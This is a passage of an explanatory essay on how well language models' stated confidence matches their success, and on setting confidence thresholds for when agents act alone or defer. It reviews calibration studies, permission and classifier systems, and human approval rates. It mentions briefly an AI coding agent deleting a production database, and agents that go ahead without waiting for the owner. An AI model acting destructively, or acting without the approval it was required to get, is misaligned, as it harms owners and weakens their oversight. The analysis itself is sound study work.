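Model A in the invented example needs two rounds. Case law makes up half of its answers, with a confidence of 0.7 and a success rate of 0.5, so step 2 gives 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. The result for repairs is the same. One round changes the confidence for case law to 0.5, and the other changes the confidence for repairs to 0.9. The Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.19 and then to 0.17. Each drop equals the amount calculated in step 2, which is why the loop can't run forever.

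This method doesn't depend on why a domain is miscalibrated. It corrects Model A, whose only fault is that its confidence doesn't account for difficulty, and it would correct Model B in the same way. So if correcting by domain helps, that is not evidence that the subject caused the error.

### When errors follow the reasoning instead of the topic

Fedorova and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with four sets of questions. After each answer, they asked the model in a separate prompt whether the answer was correct, and used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. A program grouped questions with similar content into topics, producing 39 for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects.

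The team then compared three ways of correcting the model's confidence. The simplest used the same correction for all answers, replacing each confidence score with the share of answers in its confidence band that were right. Another fitted a separate correction for each topic. The third ignored topics and used properties of the model's written reasoning. Another model identified these properties by reading the reasoning for each answer and answering ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether it expressed uncertainty and whether it seriously considered at least two answers.

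The table gives the error that remained in the worst topic on new questions, measured as the square root of K in percentage points. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and TriviaQA and PopQA contain questions with short factual answers.

| Question set | One map for all | Corrected by topic | Corrected by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 18 | 17 |
| MMLU-Pro | 36 | 26 | 30 |
| TriviaQA | 29 | 21 | 24 |
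| PopQA | 66 | 30 | 44 |

Confidence that is right on average can evidently be very wrong in some topics. These figures exaggerate the problem, because the worst result among several dozen topics is partly due to chance, especially when an MMLU topic had only about 160 test answers. The average of K over all topics is a fairer measure, and it shows that topic mattered much more on PopQA than on MMLU. Correcting by topic reduced the average from 0.041 to 0.009 on PopQA, but only from 0.011 to 0.008 on MMLU.

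Even a topic that looks calibrated can contain large errors that cancel out. After correcting confidence by topic, Fedorova and colleagues looked at answers about computer security with a confidence of 70 to 80 percent. Confidence averaged 76.1 percent, and 74.7 percent of the answers were right. But when the model had treated several answers as plausible in its reasoning, only 50.0 percent were right, compared with 90.6 percent of the other 53 answers. The published percentages imply that the less accurate group had only 34 answers, but a 41-point difference is too large to attribute to chance.

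Fedorova and colleagues found the same kind of error in six MMLU topics: computer security, human development, the psychology of learning, nutrition, human geography and applied ethics. They plotted the errors left by the single map for answers that the model had originally given 90 to 100 percent confidence. In all six topics, the corrected confidence was too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it didn't.

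This helps explain why correcting by reasoning worked as well as correcting by topic on MMLU, even though it used no information about topics. If a model hesitates more often on nutrition questions than on geography questions, a single map for both will leave it overconfident about nutrition. The cause would be how often it hesitates, which is closer to difficulty than to subject. On PopQA, however, correcting by topic removed much more of the error in the worst topic than correcting by reasoning did, so the properties of the reasoning did not capture everything that differed between topics.

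### Medicine

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) found that training a model on medical text made its confidence in medicine less reliable. The study compared the general model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version that its developers trained further on medical text, on two tasks. In one, the models read a clinical note and chose the definition of a medical term from five options. In the other, they decided whether a word in a note was jargon.

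| Task | Questions | General model correct | Medical model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a definition | 1,495 | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Identifying jargon | 2,990 | 58.8% | 53.1% |

The medical model was clearly more overconfident on both tasks, particularly in its high-confidence answers. On the definitions, the two models' accuracy differed by only 2 points, so difficulty can hardly explain a large difference in calibration.

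On the jargon task, the medical model was wrong and the general model right in 368 cases. In all but one of these, the medical model mistook an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction," for jargon. Its average preference for the wrong answer across the 368 cases was equivalent to about 95 percent confidence. The general model made 197 errors that the medical model avoided, nearly all of them missed jargon, and its average preference for the wrong answer in those cases was equivalent to about 84 percent confidence.

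Keng and Sun caution that they can't isolate the effect of medical training, because the developers' choice of data and training method may also have mattered. They compared only one pair of small models, which is enough to show that a specialist model can be less well calibrated in its own field, but not that this is usual.

High confidence on medical questions isn't by itself evidence that the subject affects calibration. The older study of licensing exam questions, for example, didn't compare medicine with another subject on which accuracy was the same.

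### Law, software and languages

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests more recent models' factual knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Models may decline to answer. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining leaves the score unchanged, and guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

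When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, reported that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 led in business; and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. These rankings show that reliability in a domain depends on the model, but not whether calibration does, because the score depends both on how many questions a model can answer correctly and on how often it declines the ones it can't. A model that gets 60 percent right and 20 percent wrong scores 40, and so does one that gets 45 percent right and 5 percent wrong.

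The test also measures the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. Combined with accuracy, this rate could separate the effect of domain from that of difficulty. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of questions right in both law and health. If it answers another 30 percent wrongly in law but only 10 percent in health, it is much worse at recognizing its limits in law.

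Overall results suggest that guessing is still common among the newest models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard listed Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort with an accuracy of 67 percent and a score of 43. This implies that it answered about 24 percent of the questions wrongly, or roughly three quarters of those it did not get right. These figures don't show that the model was highly confident in its wrong answers, since a model may guess even when it has doubts.

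The leaderboard also compares models' software engineering scores in different programming languages. But it rescales the scores separately for each language, so the best model in each gets the top color and the worst gets the bottom one. The colors therefore help in choosing a model for a given language, but they can't show whether models in general are less reliable in a rare language than in a common one. The comparison of the six domains uses the same kind of rescaling.

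Comparing languages could be a cleaner test than comparing subjects, because the same task can be set in more than one language. A researcher could ask for the same program in Python and in a rarely used programming language, or ask the same question in English and in a less-used human language. Artificial Analysis already runs Global-MMLU-Lite, a short multilingual version of MMLU, to measure knowledge and reasoning. To compare calibration with such a test, the researcher would also have to record the model's confidence and compare sets of questions that it gets right equally often in each language, because lower accuracy in one language would not establish worse calibration.

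### Which differences recur across models

The most consistent ranking of domains comes from a study of discrimination, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and used the probabilities of their answer tokens as confidence. The measure was

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

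H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and I is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. A value of 0 means that confidence carries no information about correctness. The table gives results on trivia questions, and higher is better.

| Domain | Llama-3 Instruct | Mistral | Llama-3 Base | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture and entertainment | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.275 |
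| Arts and literature | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.191 |
| History and politics | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.143 |
| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |
| Sports | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.127 |

Science and technology was the weakest domain for all four models. The other domains, apart from sports, also ranked in the same order for every model. Sports ranged from the best domain for Llama-3 Instruct to the second worst for its base version.

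Some of these differences are very small. Gemma-2's results for geography and science are almost equal, and geography was its weakest domain in an earlier version of the paper. Cacioli corrected the results after finding that the automatic scoring had missed many correct answers inside longer sentences, including 53 percent of one model's. The corrected scoring still misses some. If it misses more of them in science, confidence there will look less informative than it is.

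The shared order may also reflect difficulty. Baranski and Petrusic found that people's confidence separates right from wrong less well as judgments get harder, and the same could be true of these models if science was their hardest subject. Dividing by H adjusts for how uncertain the outcomes are, but not for how easy the mistakes are to detect. Without accuracy for each domain, we can't compare domains at equal difficulty. The results also don't measure overconfidence.

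*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) removed difficulty altogether by giving nine models the same numbers in different settings. The models summed up lists of 100 probabilities, choosing for each list one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The prompts presented the numbers as forecasts of floods, cancer, severe drug reactions, gambling results, good restaurants or sightings of the northern lights. A model scored well if it used stronger phrases for higher probabilities and used the whole range.

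The setting changed most models' scores, but no setting consistently raised or lowered them. There was also no consistent pattern when settings were grouped by how much was at stake or by whether one person or many were affected. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for describing likelihood and was largely unaffected by the setting. Most of the other models were small, so larger models may not have this weakness. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested how models put a given probability into words, not how well they judge their own answers. Still, their results show that the domain can change how a model expresses confidence even when the odds are the same.

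Even where several models share the same order of domains, the gaps between domains vary in size from model to model. In Cacioli's study, confidence removed 28 percent of the uncertainty about geography answers for Llama-3 Base and 8 percent for Gemma-2. The old model's record is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a new one, and an owner who switches models needs a new record of results in each domain.

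## What miscalibration does to a confidence threshold

A confidence gate lets an agent act alone when its reported confidence is above a threshold, so an error in that confidence matters only if it changes the decision. At a threshold of 80 percent, an agent that reports 99 percent when its real chance of success is 90 percent still makes the right choice. An owner needs to know where the threshold should be set before working out which errors do damage.

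### The threshold rule

Suppose that a successful action is worth S, a failed one costs F, and deferring is worth D. If the chance of success is p, acting is worth pS − (1 − p)F on average. Acting is better than deferring when

pS − (1 − p)F > D

p(S + F) > D + F

p > (D + F) / (S + F)

With S = 1, F = 4 and D = 0, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. One failure cancels four successes, so the agent breaks even when four actions in five succeed. If F is 99 instead of 4, the threshold rises to 0.99. If F stays at 4 but asking annoys the owner enough that D is −0.2, the threshold falls to 0.76.

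The rule comes from pattern recognition, where a system may decline to classify a doubtful character or image. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best tradeoff between errors and refusals. The usual version assigns a loss of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to an error and c to a refusal, and the system answers only if its chance of being right is above 1 − c. In the example, failure is 5 worse than success and deferring is 1 worse, so c is 1/5, or 0.2, and the threshold is again 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same value of c to point out that the system only needs to know whether the probability is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

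The p in the rule is the true chance of success, but an owner has only the agent's confidence as an estimate of it. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) note in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow proved the rule optimal assuming the probabilities are known exactly. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) add in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, that using one threshold everywhere assumes confidence is equally well calibrated everywhere.

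### A gate that does worse than no gate

Suppose a coding agent gets equal numbers of two kinds of database task. Routine edits succeed 95 percent of the time, but the agent states a confidence of 0.78. Migrations, which move existing data into a new structure, succeed half the time, but the agent states 0.85. With the payoffs above, the threshold is 0.8.

| Kind of work | Stated confidence | Share that succeed | Gap | Average value of acting | Gate at 0.8 |
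|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 0.78 | 95% | −17 | +0.75 | defers |
| Migrations | 0.85 | 50% | +35 | −1.50 | acts |

The gate gets both decisions wrong. The agent has to ask before making the edits, which it could safely make alone, but it can perform the migrations without asking. The next table compares this gate with other policies.

| Policy | Edits | Migrations | Average per task |
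|---|---|---|---|
| Gate at 0.8 on stated confidence | 0 | −1.50 | −0.75 |
| Always act | +0.75 | −1.50 | −0.375 |
| Always defer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate at 0.8 on true chances | +0.75 | 0 | +0.375 |

An owner would do better to ignore the agent's confidence and let it do everything, because the profit on the edits would then cover half of the loss on the migrations. Yet the agent's overall calibration doesn't look alarming. Its confidence averages 81.5 percent and 72.5 percent of its work succeeds, a gap of 9 points, which is also the average gap Michael and colleagues found across eleven language models.

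Moving the threshold doesn't help, because even the best setting earns zero. With a threshold below 0.78, the agent does everything without asking. Between 0.78 and 0.85, it does only the migrations without asking, and above 0.85 it asks before doing anything.

Suppose the agent states 0.88 on the edits instead of 0.78, and nothing else changes. At a threshold of 0.8, it performs both kinds of work and loses 0.375 a task. At a threshold of 0.87, it performs the edits, asks about the migrations and earns 0.375 a task, as much as a gate that used the true chances. This agent is more overconfident than the first one, with an average gap of 14 points, but its owner can fix the gate just by raising the threshold.

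### When moving the threshold is enough

The second agent is more confident about the work it does better, but the first is more confident about the work it does worse.

A pure hard-easy pattern doesn't change the order of tasks by confidence. If average confidence follows the line f = a + b·d and b is above zero, a task with a higher chance of success gets higher confidence, however wrong the numbers are. The owner can therefore set the threshold at the confidence that corresponds to a true chance of 0.8. For the judge described earlier, with a = 0.45 and b = 0.4, that threshold is 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.77.

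The repair works less well as the line gets flatter, because confidence also varies from task to task for reasons unrelated to the chance of success. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the owner always picks the best threshold for the same mix of edits and migrations. The table does not account for the ends of the confidence scale.

| Slope b | Difference in average confidence between edits and migrations | Best average value per task |
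|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 45 points | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 36 points | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 18 points | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 9 points | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 points | 0.01 |

At a slope of 0.8, the gate still yields nine-tenths of the possible 0.375. At 0.1, it yields almost nothing, because the threshold that blocks most migrations also blocks most edits. Of the OpenAI models that Han and colleagues tested, o3 had a slope of 0.38, while o1 and o3-mini had slopes below 0.1. A gate based on the confidence of those last two models would be nearly useless unless their confidence varied very little for other reasons.

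A model can be more confident in a domain where it is less accurate, as in some of the results described earlier. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o was 10 points more confident on a set of factual questions where it got 31 percent right than on one where it got 74 percent right. Judging by these averages, any threshold that lets through the easier set also lets through the harder one. Michael and colleagues' models averaged 92 percent confidence on true-or-false trivia, where they got 82 percent right, and 82 percent confidence on reading passages, where they got 94 percent right. If a failure did nine times as much harm as a success did good, the right threshold would be 0.9. A gate that applied this threshold to the average confidence on each test would let the models answer the trivia and defer on the reading passages. Counting each success as 1, answering the trivia would lose about 0.8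 per question, while answering the reading passages would gain about 0.4.

Individual questions vary around these averages, so a real gate would be wrong less consistently than the averages suggest. The order can also depend on the prompt. GPT-4o's order was correct when Xu and colleagues asked for its confidence without asking for an answer.

### Two experiments on deferral

Confidence can also be too weakly related to success for any threshold to work. Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle studied this in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (May 2026), using models that recognize what a person is doing, as a robot would have to before deciding whether to act. They trained the same model on between 5 and 70 percent of the available data to get versions of different ability. In the weakest versions, confidence was only a faint and unstable sign of which answers were wrong. It became dependable at about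 33 percent accuracy on one set of recordings, 58 percent on another and 70 percent on the third, so there is no general level of accuracy at which a threshold starts to work.

Above that level, seven confidence measures, including some that required running the model 30 times, led to nearly the same decisions about when to act. The choice of threshold mattered much more than the choice of measure. On the second set of recordings, the model was wrong 36.5 percent of the time overall and 19.9 percent of the time on the tenth of cases where it was most confident. Even at that lower error rate, with S = 1 and F = 4, the robot would barely break even on those cases, and it would have to hand over the other nine-tenths.

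Gaus and colleagues also connected the model to a simulated robot. As they let the model act alone more often, the robot's collision rate rose from 7 to 35 percent. The simulation used an arbitrary rule to match activities to turning left, turning right or going straight, so it illustrates the consequences of acting on a wrong answer but provides little evidence about real navigation.

*System Switch* (Bailo, October 2026) tested deferral from one model to another. Small, fast models chose commands in the shooting game Doom, such as attacking, collecting an item or leaving through the exit. A slower model that reasons before answering could take over the decisions they were least confident about. On 600 saved situations, Bailo passed 30 percent of decisions to the slower model, selecting them either by confidence or at random, and compared the results. On its own, the slower model got 69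 percent of decisions right.

| Fast model | Accuracy alone | AUROC, all situations | AUROC within one kind of situation | Gain over random deferral, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 56% | 0.89 | 0.52 | +15 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 59% | 0.77 | 0.65 | +5 |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.61 | 0.74 | −1 |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.60 | 0.77 | −2 |

Deferring a model's least confident decisions helped only when its confidence predicted whether it was right. Deferral raised the base version of Laya from 56 to 75 percent accuracy, close to the 76 percent that a perfect choice of what to defer would have given. Kev and Strands were slightly more accurate than Laya without deferral, but deferring their least confident decisions was no better than deferring at random. Across nine fast models, each tested with the answer options in two orders, the rank correlation between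 AUROC and the gain from deferring was 0.87.

The two AUROC columns show why. Within any one kind of situation, Laya's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. But its confidence was high on fights, where it was right 98 percent of the time, and low on exits, where it was never right. For Kev and Strands, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well within each kind of situation, but its level didn't match accuracy well across kinds. This is a milder form of the edits-and-migrations problem, and these two models would probably have done better with a separate threshold for each kind of situation.

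The size of the gain is less certain than the pattern. An answer counts as "right" if it agrees with a set of hand-written rules. Bailo also first chose the best model and deferral rate on the same questions used to measure the gain. Choosing them on separate games gave a gain of 13 points, and 8 points when the answer options were in random order.

The value of deferring also depends on what takes over. A fast model trained on the game got 86 percent of decisions right alone and 84 percent after passing 30 percent of them to the slower model, because the slower model was worse at the task. In live play, the slower model took a median of 9 to 29 seconds per decision in the main versions, while the game continued. No version reached the exit, and a fixed exploration rule covered as much of the map as the slower model's plans.

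### From miscalibration to misdirected autonomy

The argument that miscalibration leads an agent to act alone in the wrong places has five premises:

1. The agent acts alone when its confidence passes a single threshold and defers otherwise.
2. Whether it should act depends on its true chance of success and on what is at stake.
3. Confidence differs from the true chance by different amounts on different kinds of task, enough to put some kinds on the wrong side of the threshold.
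4. Owners delegate enough of those tasks for the errors to matter.
5. No test, backup or other safeguard prevents most of the resulting harm.

If all five hold, the agent acts where it should ask and asks where it could safely act.

The second premise follows from the threshold rule if the owner cares about average results. An owner who could not survive losing a single database would need a stricter rule than one based on averages.

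The third has good support from question answering, though it requires more than a large gap between confidence and accuracy. An agent that states 0.82 on work that succeeds 99 percent of the time is 17 points underconfident, but a gate at 0.8 still correctly lets that work through. There is less evidence for agents. Kaddour and colleagues' coding agents were far too confident in their patches, but that overall gap doesn't show that the agents rank one kind of work wrongly against another.

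The fifth varies between owners. A mistaken edit in a project with good tests wastes a few minutes, so F in the threshold rule is small. Claude Opus 5's deletion of a production database did more harm because the backups restored only part of the data.

The first and fourth premises are the most open to objection because they concern how people set up agents and what they ask the agents to do.

### Miscalibration as a diagnosis of other failures

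A paper from November 2026 extends the charge of miscalibration well beyond confidence thresholds. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that many failures that researchers study separately are mismatches between what a model produces and what it should match. They distinguish four types:

- Probabilistic: a model asked for a random number from 1 to 10 picks 7 more than 60 percent of the time.
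- Semantic: a model is confident about a false statement.
- Distributional: a model asked for stories or opinions produces a few clichés instead of the range that people would.
- Metacognitive: a model misjudges its own competence, and so acts, asks for help or uses a tool at the wrong times.

The metacognitive type covers both of the gate's mistakes in the worked example. It also covers errors in decisions without an explicit threshold, such as whether an agent looks something up or relies on memory. Hu and colleagues stress that these errors can spread, because each decision affects what the agent does next.

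They consider the objection that the four types have different causes and need different remedies, and reply that such remedies are patches. For example, a system that sends each question to a specialist model must itself choose the right specialist. They describe their framework as "diagnostic rather than causal", but then say that lasting progress requires treating a shared root, which is a claim about causes that the framework does not support. In the worked example a patch is enough, since an owner who sets a separate threshold for migrations gets the full 0.375 without changing the model.

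Hu and colleagues also reject the view that calibration will improve by itself as models do. They cite research on how errors build up as a model generates text, in which models with 70 billion parameters were no better calibrated than models with half a billion. But in Michael and colleagues' life-table test, reasoning models responded to difficulty much better than chat models, so progress has brought some improvement on at least one task.

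### What deployed agents ask about

Most of the developers' documents on permissions describe gates based on the type of action and don't mention the agent's confidence. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its standard setting lets it read files, make edits and run commands in the project folder by itself, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. Calls to outside tools labeled destructive always need approval. Owners can have a second AI agent review these requests, grading how risky an action is and whether the user authorized it. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes a broader rule for the company's Work assistant, which asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system.

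Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that replaces human approval of actions by the company's coding agent. The classifier checks each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

These systems weaken the first premise. In the threshold rule's terms, they estimate F and leave out p. When F is very large, the threshold is close to 1, and asking every time is nearly the same as using the correct gate. In the worked example, always requiring approval for migrations and never for edits would achieve the full 0.375.

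A rule based on task type works less well when a type includes both easy and hard cases. If half of the migrations succeed 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent, the agent should do the first half without asking, for an average value of 0.5 each. Asking about every migration instead loses an average of 0.125 per task across both halves. Type-based rules also leave much to the agent's own judgment. Inside the Codex sandbox, an agent can make a bad edit without triggering a review, and whether it stops to check its work depends on how sure it is.

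Some products do use confidence to decide when to act. Cognition's coding agent Devin rates its chances of success as green, yellow or red. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) reported that the agent would wait for approval when unsure of its plan and otherwise proceed, and that green ratings were twice as likely as red ones to end in code that the owner accepted. That is evidence of discrimination, but the acceptance rates could be 90 and 45 percent or 40 and 20, and only the first pair would justify letting green tasks run unattended. Cognition also suggests having a green label on a task start a new session to carry it out. According to a more recent Cognition description of how Devin handles plans, the agent by default waits thirty seconds for feedback and then goes ahead, so in effect it doesn't defer to an owner who is away from the screen.

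GitHub is the closest match to the first premise. Its agents can sort bug reports and requests, and each change they propose has a confidence level. Changes below a level set for the project wait for approval. The stakes are low because most of the changes are to labels and priorities, which anyone can correct. Even so, the owner can also tell the agent to hold particular kinds of change for review regardless of confidence.

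Anthropic's tests also cast doubt on the worked example's assumption that deferring a bad action prevents it. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent refused it. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, but the refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 requests.

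The threshold rule can take this into account. Suppose the owner approves every good action, stops a share r of the bad ones, and loses k each time the agent asks. Asking then avoids an average loss of (1 − p)rF at a cost of k, so acting without asking is better when

p > 1 − k / (rF)

With F = 4 and k = 0.1, an owner who stops every bad action should set the threshold at 0.975, while one who stops 13.6 percent of them should set it at about 0.82. The second threshold is lower because asking achieves less, not because the agent's actions are safer. A badly calibrated gate could reduce the share of bad actions the owner stops, because someone who gets many requests about safe edits has good reason to stop reading them.

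### Separate thresholds for separate domains

If one threshold can't fit two domains, an owner can set a separate one for each. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.7 for edits and 0.9 for migrations gives the correct decision every time.

Fumera and colleagues proposed using a separate confidence threshold for each class in image classification. They showed that when estimated probabilities are too high for one class and too low for another, separate thresholds can give the best decisions, but no single threshold does. They tested this on images of farmland near Feltwell, England, using two classifiers that sorted pixels into sugar beets, stubble, bare soil, potatoes and carrots. When the classifiers could leave up to 20 percent of the 5,820 test pixels unclassified, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one.

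This result is weaker than it looks because the team chose the thresholds on the same pixels it used to compare them, and five adjustable thresholds will fit any data better than one. The team's proof that separate thresholds can always do at least as well as a single one is correct but trivial, since setting them all to the same value reproduces the single threshold.

Each threshold needs its own records, and Hendrickx and colleagues list the extra data and computation as drawbacks of this method. Twenty past migrations are enough for an owner to be fairly sure that a 50 percent success rate is below 80 percent, but it takes about 300 to be similarly sure that a 75 percent rate is. Hendrickx and colleagues also describe correcting the confidence itself so that one threshold suffices, but this needs much the same records.

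Separate thresholds for each domain don't help with errors inside a domain either. The computer security answers that Fedorova and colleagues examined had similar confidence, but they were right much less often when the model's reasoning had treated several answers as plausible. Any confidence threshold for computer security would treat most answers in those two groups the same way.

New kinds of work are a further problem because the agent has no track record on them and its confidence may be no lower than on familiar work. Gaus and colleagues left some activities out of training, then tested the model on them. On one set of recordings, its average confidence was 74 percent on the unseen activities and 66 percent on the familiar ones. Every answer about an unseen activity was wrong, since the model could only name activities from its training. An owner can require approval for any kind of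 work without a track record, but needs a way to identify new work that doesn't rely on the agent's confidence.

### The mix of tasks that people delegate

The worked example had equal numbers of edits and migrations. But owners choose what to delegate, and they may rarely hand over work that an agent does badly. The table changes only the share of migrations in the example.

| Share of migrations | Average gap, in points | Gate at 0.8 | Always act | Correct gate |
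|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −12 | −0.150 | +0.525 | +0.675 |
| 33% | 0 | −0.495 | +0.008 | +0.503 |
| 50% | +9 | −0.750 | −0.375 | +0.375 |
| 80% | +25 | −1.200 | −1.050 | +0.150 |

The objection is partly right, because the gate loses little when there are few migrations. But the owner still gives up nearly all the value of the edits, because the agent keeps asking about them. The same agent looks underconfident to an owner with few migrations and overconfident to an owner with many. When one task in three is a migration, it looks perfectly calibrated on average, but the gate still loses almost half a point per task.

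The mix of tasks also affects tests of calibration. A benchmark, like a quiz full of surprising answers, can make an agent look more or less overconfident than it will be on the work people give it. There is little public information about that work. The Decoder, reporting on a study by Anthropic, described agents as common in software development and rare elsewhere. In that study, some form of human oversight covered 87 percent of the steps agents took on simple tasks through Anthropic's programming interface, and 67 percent on complex ones. If complex tasks fail more often, people are watching less closely where agents are more likely to go wrong. Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often on complex tasks, as it should, but that doesn't show that it asked about the right steps.

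A confidence threshold also limits what the agent's owner can learn. If a person does the work whenever the agent defers, the agent's record contains only the tasks that passed the threshold. In the worked example, the owner would see migrations failing half the time at 85 percent confidence, but would see nothing about the edits. The owner would naturally raise the threshold, which would stop the losses but leave the agent asking about everything. The owner has to let the agent attempt some edits anyway, where mistakes are easy to undo, to discover that edits at 78 percent confidence succeed 95 percent of the time.

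## How agents judge their own chances and act on the judgement

A confidence gate depends on an agent estimating its own chances, and sometimes on the agent acting on that estimate. Quiz questions provide little evidence of how well agents do either, because they usually take one step and a wrong answer has no consequences for the model. Since late 2025, several research teams have tested agents on longer tasks, mostly programming and web research, and one team also gave the agents something to lose.

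### Predicting success before starting

Barkan and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of solving each of the BigCodeBench benchmark's 1,140 Python tasks in a single attempt. The prompt told them not to solve the task yet and warned that a later failure would have serious consequences. The models attempted the tasks in a separate step. The team turned off hidden reasoning in the models that had it, because a model could otherwise solve the whole task before estimating its chance.

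Every model overestimated its success rate despite the warning, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable Llama and GPT models were not clearly better in either respect. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and the models also appeared to get better at telling the two kinds of task apart.

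### Nine contracts

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues had each model play a contractor who receives nine programming jobs in a row. For each job, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted job earned $1 if the code passed every test and cost $1 if it didn't, while declining cost nothing. Before the next offer, the model saw its running total and the result of the job if it had accepted it.

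The team built the jobs from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used every possible order of nine solvable or unsolvable jobs, which gives 2⁹ = 512 sequences. Half of all offers were therefore solvable, and a model that accepted everything would break even, as would one that declined everything. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. In general,

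profit per offer = ½ × (share of solvable jobs accepted − share of unsolvable jobs accepted)

Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far too many jobs at first, but by the fifth offer it was accepting about half, and its profit had risen. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to make money. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many jobs it accepted and earned roughly nothing. All the models remained overconfident, predicting success more than half the time even after a run of failures.

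The models that made money had become only slightly better at telling solvable jobs from unsolvable ones, and Sonnet 3.5 had not improved at all. They profited mainly by accepting fewer jobs. The table shows how this works for a hypothetical contractor with a fixed AUROC of 0.70, assuming that its confidence follows a bell curve for each kind of job.

| Offers accepted | Solvable jobs accepted | Unsolvable jobs accepted | Profit per offer |
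|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 cents |
| 95% | 98% | 92% | 3 cents |
| 80% | 90% | 70% | 10 cents |
| 50% | 64% | 36% | 14 cents |

A contractor that accepts nearly every job makes no use of what it knows about which jobs are likely to go badly. If it declines the jobs it is least sure about, it turns down more bad jobs than good ones, so its profit rises even though it is no better at ranking jobs.

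Under the threshold rule, these payoffs make a job worth accepting when its true chance of success is above 50 percent. A model that is 30 points overconfident should therefore accept only jobs to which it gives more than an 80 percent chance. The models tended to require an estimated chance above 50 percent before accepting, which Barkan and colleagues attribute to risk aversion. This caution offset some of their overconfidence.

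### Whether the choices were rational

Barkan and colleagues conclude that all the models chose roughly rationally given their estimates, and that the estimates were the problem. In one of two tests, they found the confidence threshold that best separated accepted jobs from declined ones at each level of running profit. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions.

They then worked out how much a model would have to value money for its thresholds to make sense. Let u(w) be the value of having earned w dollars. At the threshold p, accepting and declining are equally good, so

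p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

For every model, the calculated value of money rose with profit, as it should for a rational agent. But this test can't fail. Rearranging the equation gives

u(w + 1) − u(w) = (1 − p)/p × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

Because (1 − p)/p is positive for any threshold p between 0 and 1, the formula gives each extra dollar a positive value, however odd the thresholds are.

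The evidence that the models acted rationally is therefore that their thresholds were consistent, but the design encouraged this consistency. The models wrote their estimate and decision on the same line, so they could have based the decision on the number they had just written. A model that accepts nearly everything will also look consistent, because its decisions automatically fit a very low threshold.

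Risk aversion may not explain the caution either. By the formula, a model that always requires 80 percent must value each dollar at a quarter of the one before, which is extreme for such small sums. The model may instead have been allowing for its own overconfidence, or following the prompt, which told models to decline jobs they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

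### Actions that don't follow stated beliefs

A model can act in line with its confidence even when that confidence is a poor guide to whether it will succeed. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence was more closely related to whether a model committed to an answer than to whether the answer was right.

In other settings, models act on their beliefs less consistently. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing strategic games often failed to turn accurate beliefs into good moves, even when they had stated those beliefs.

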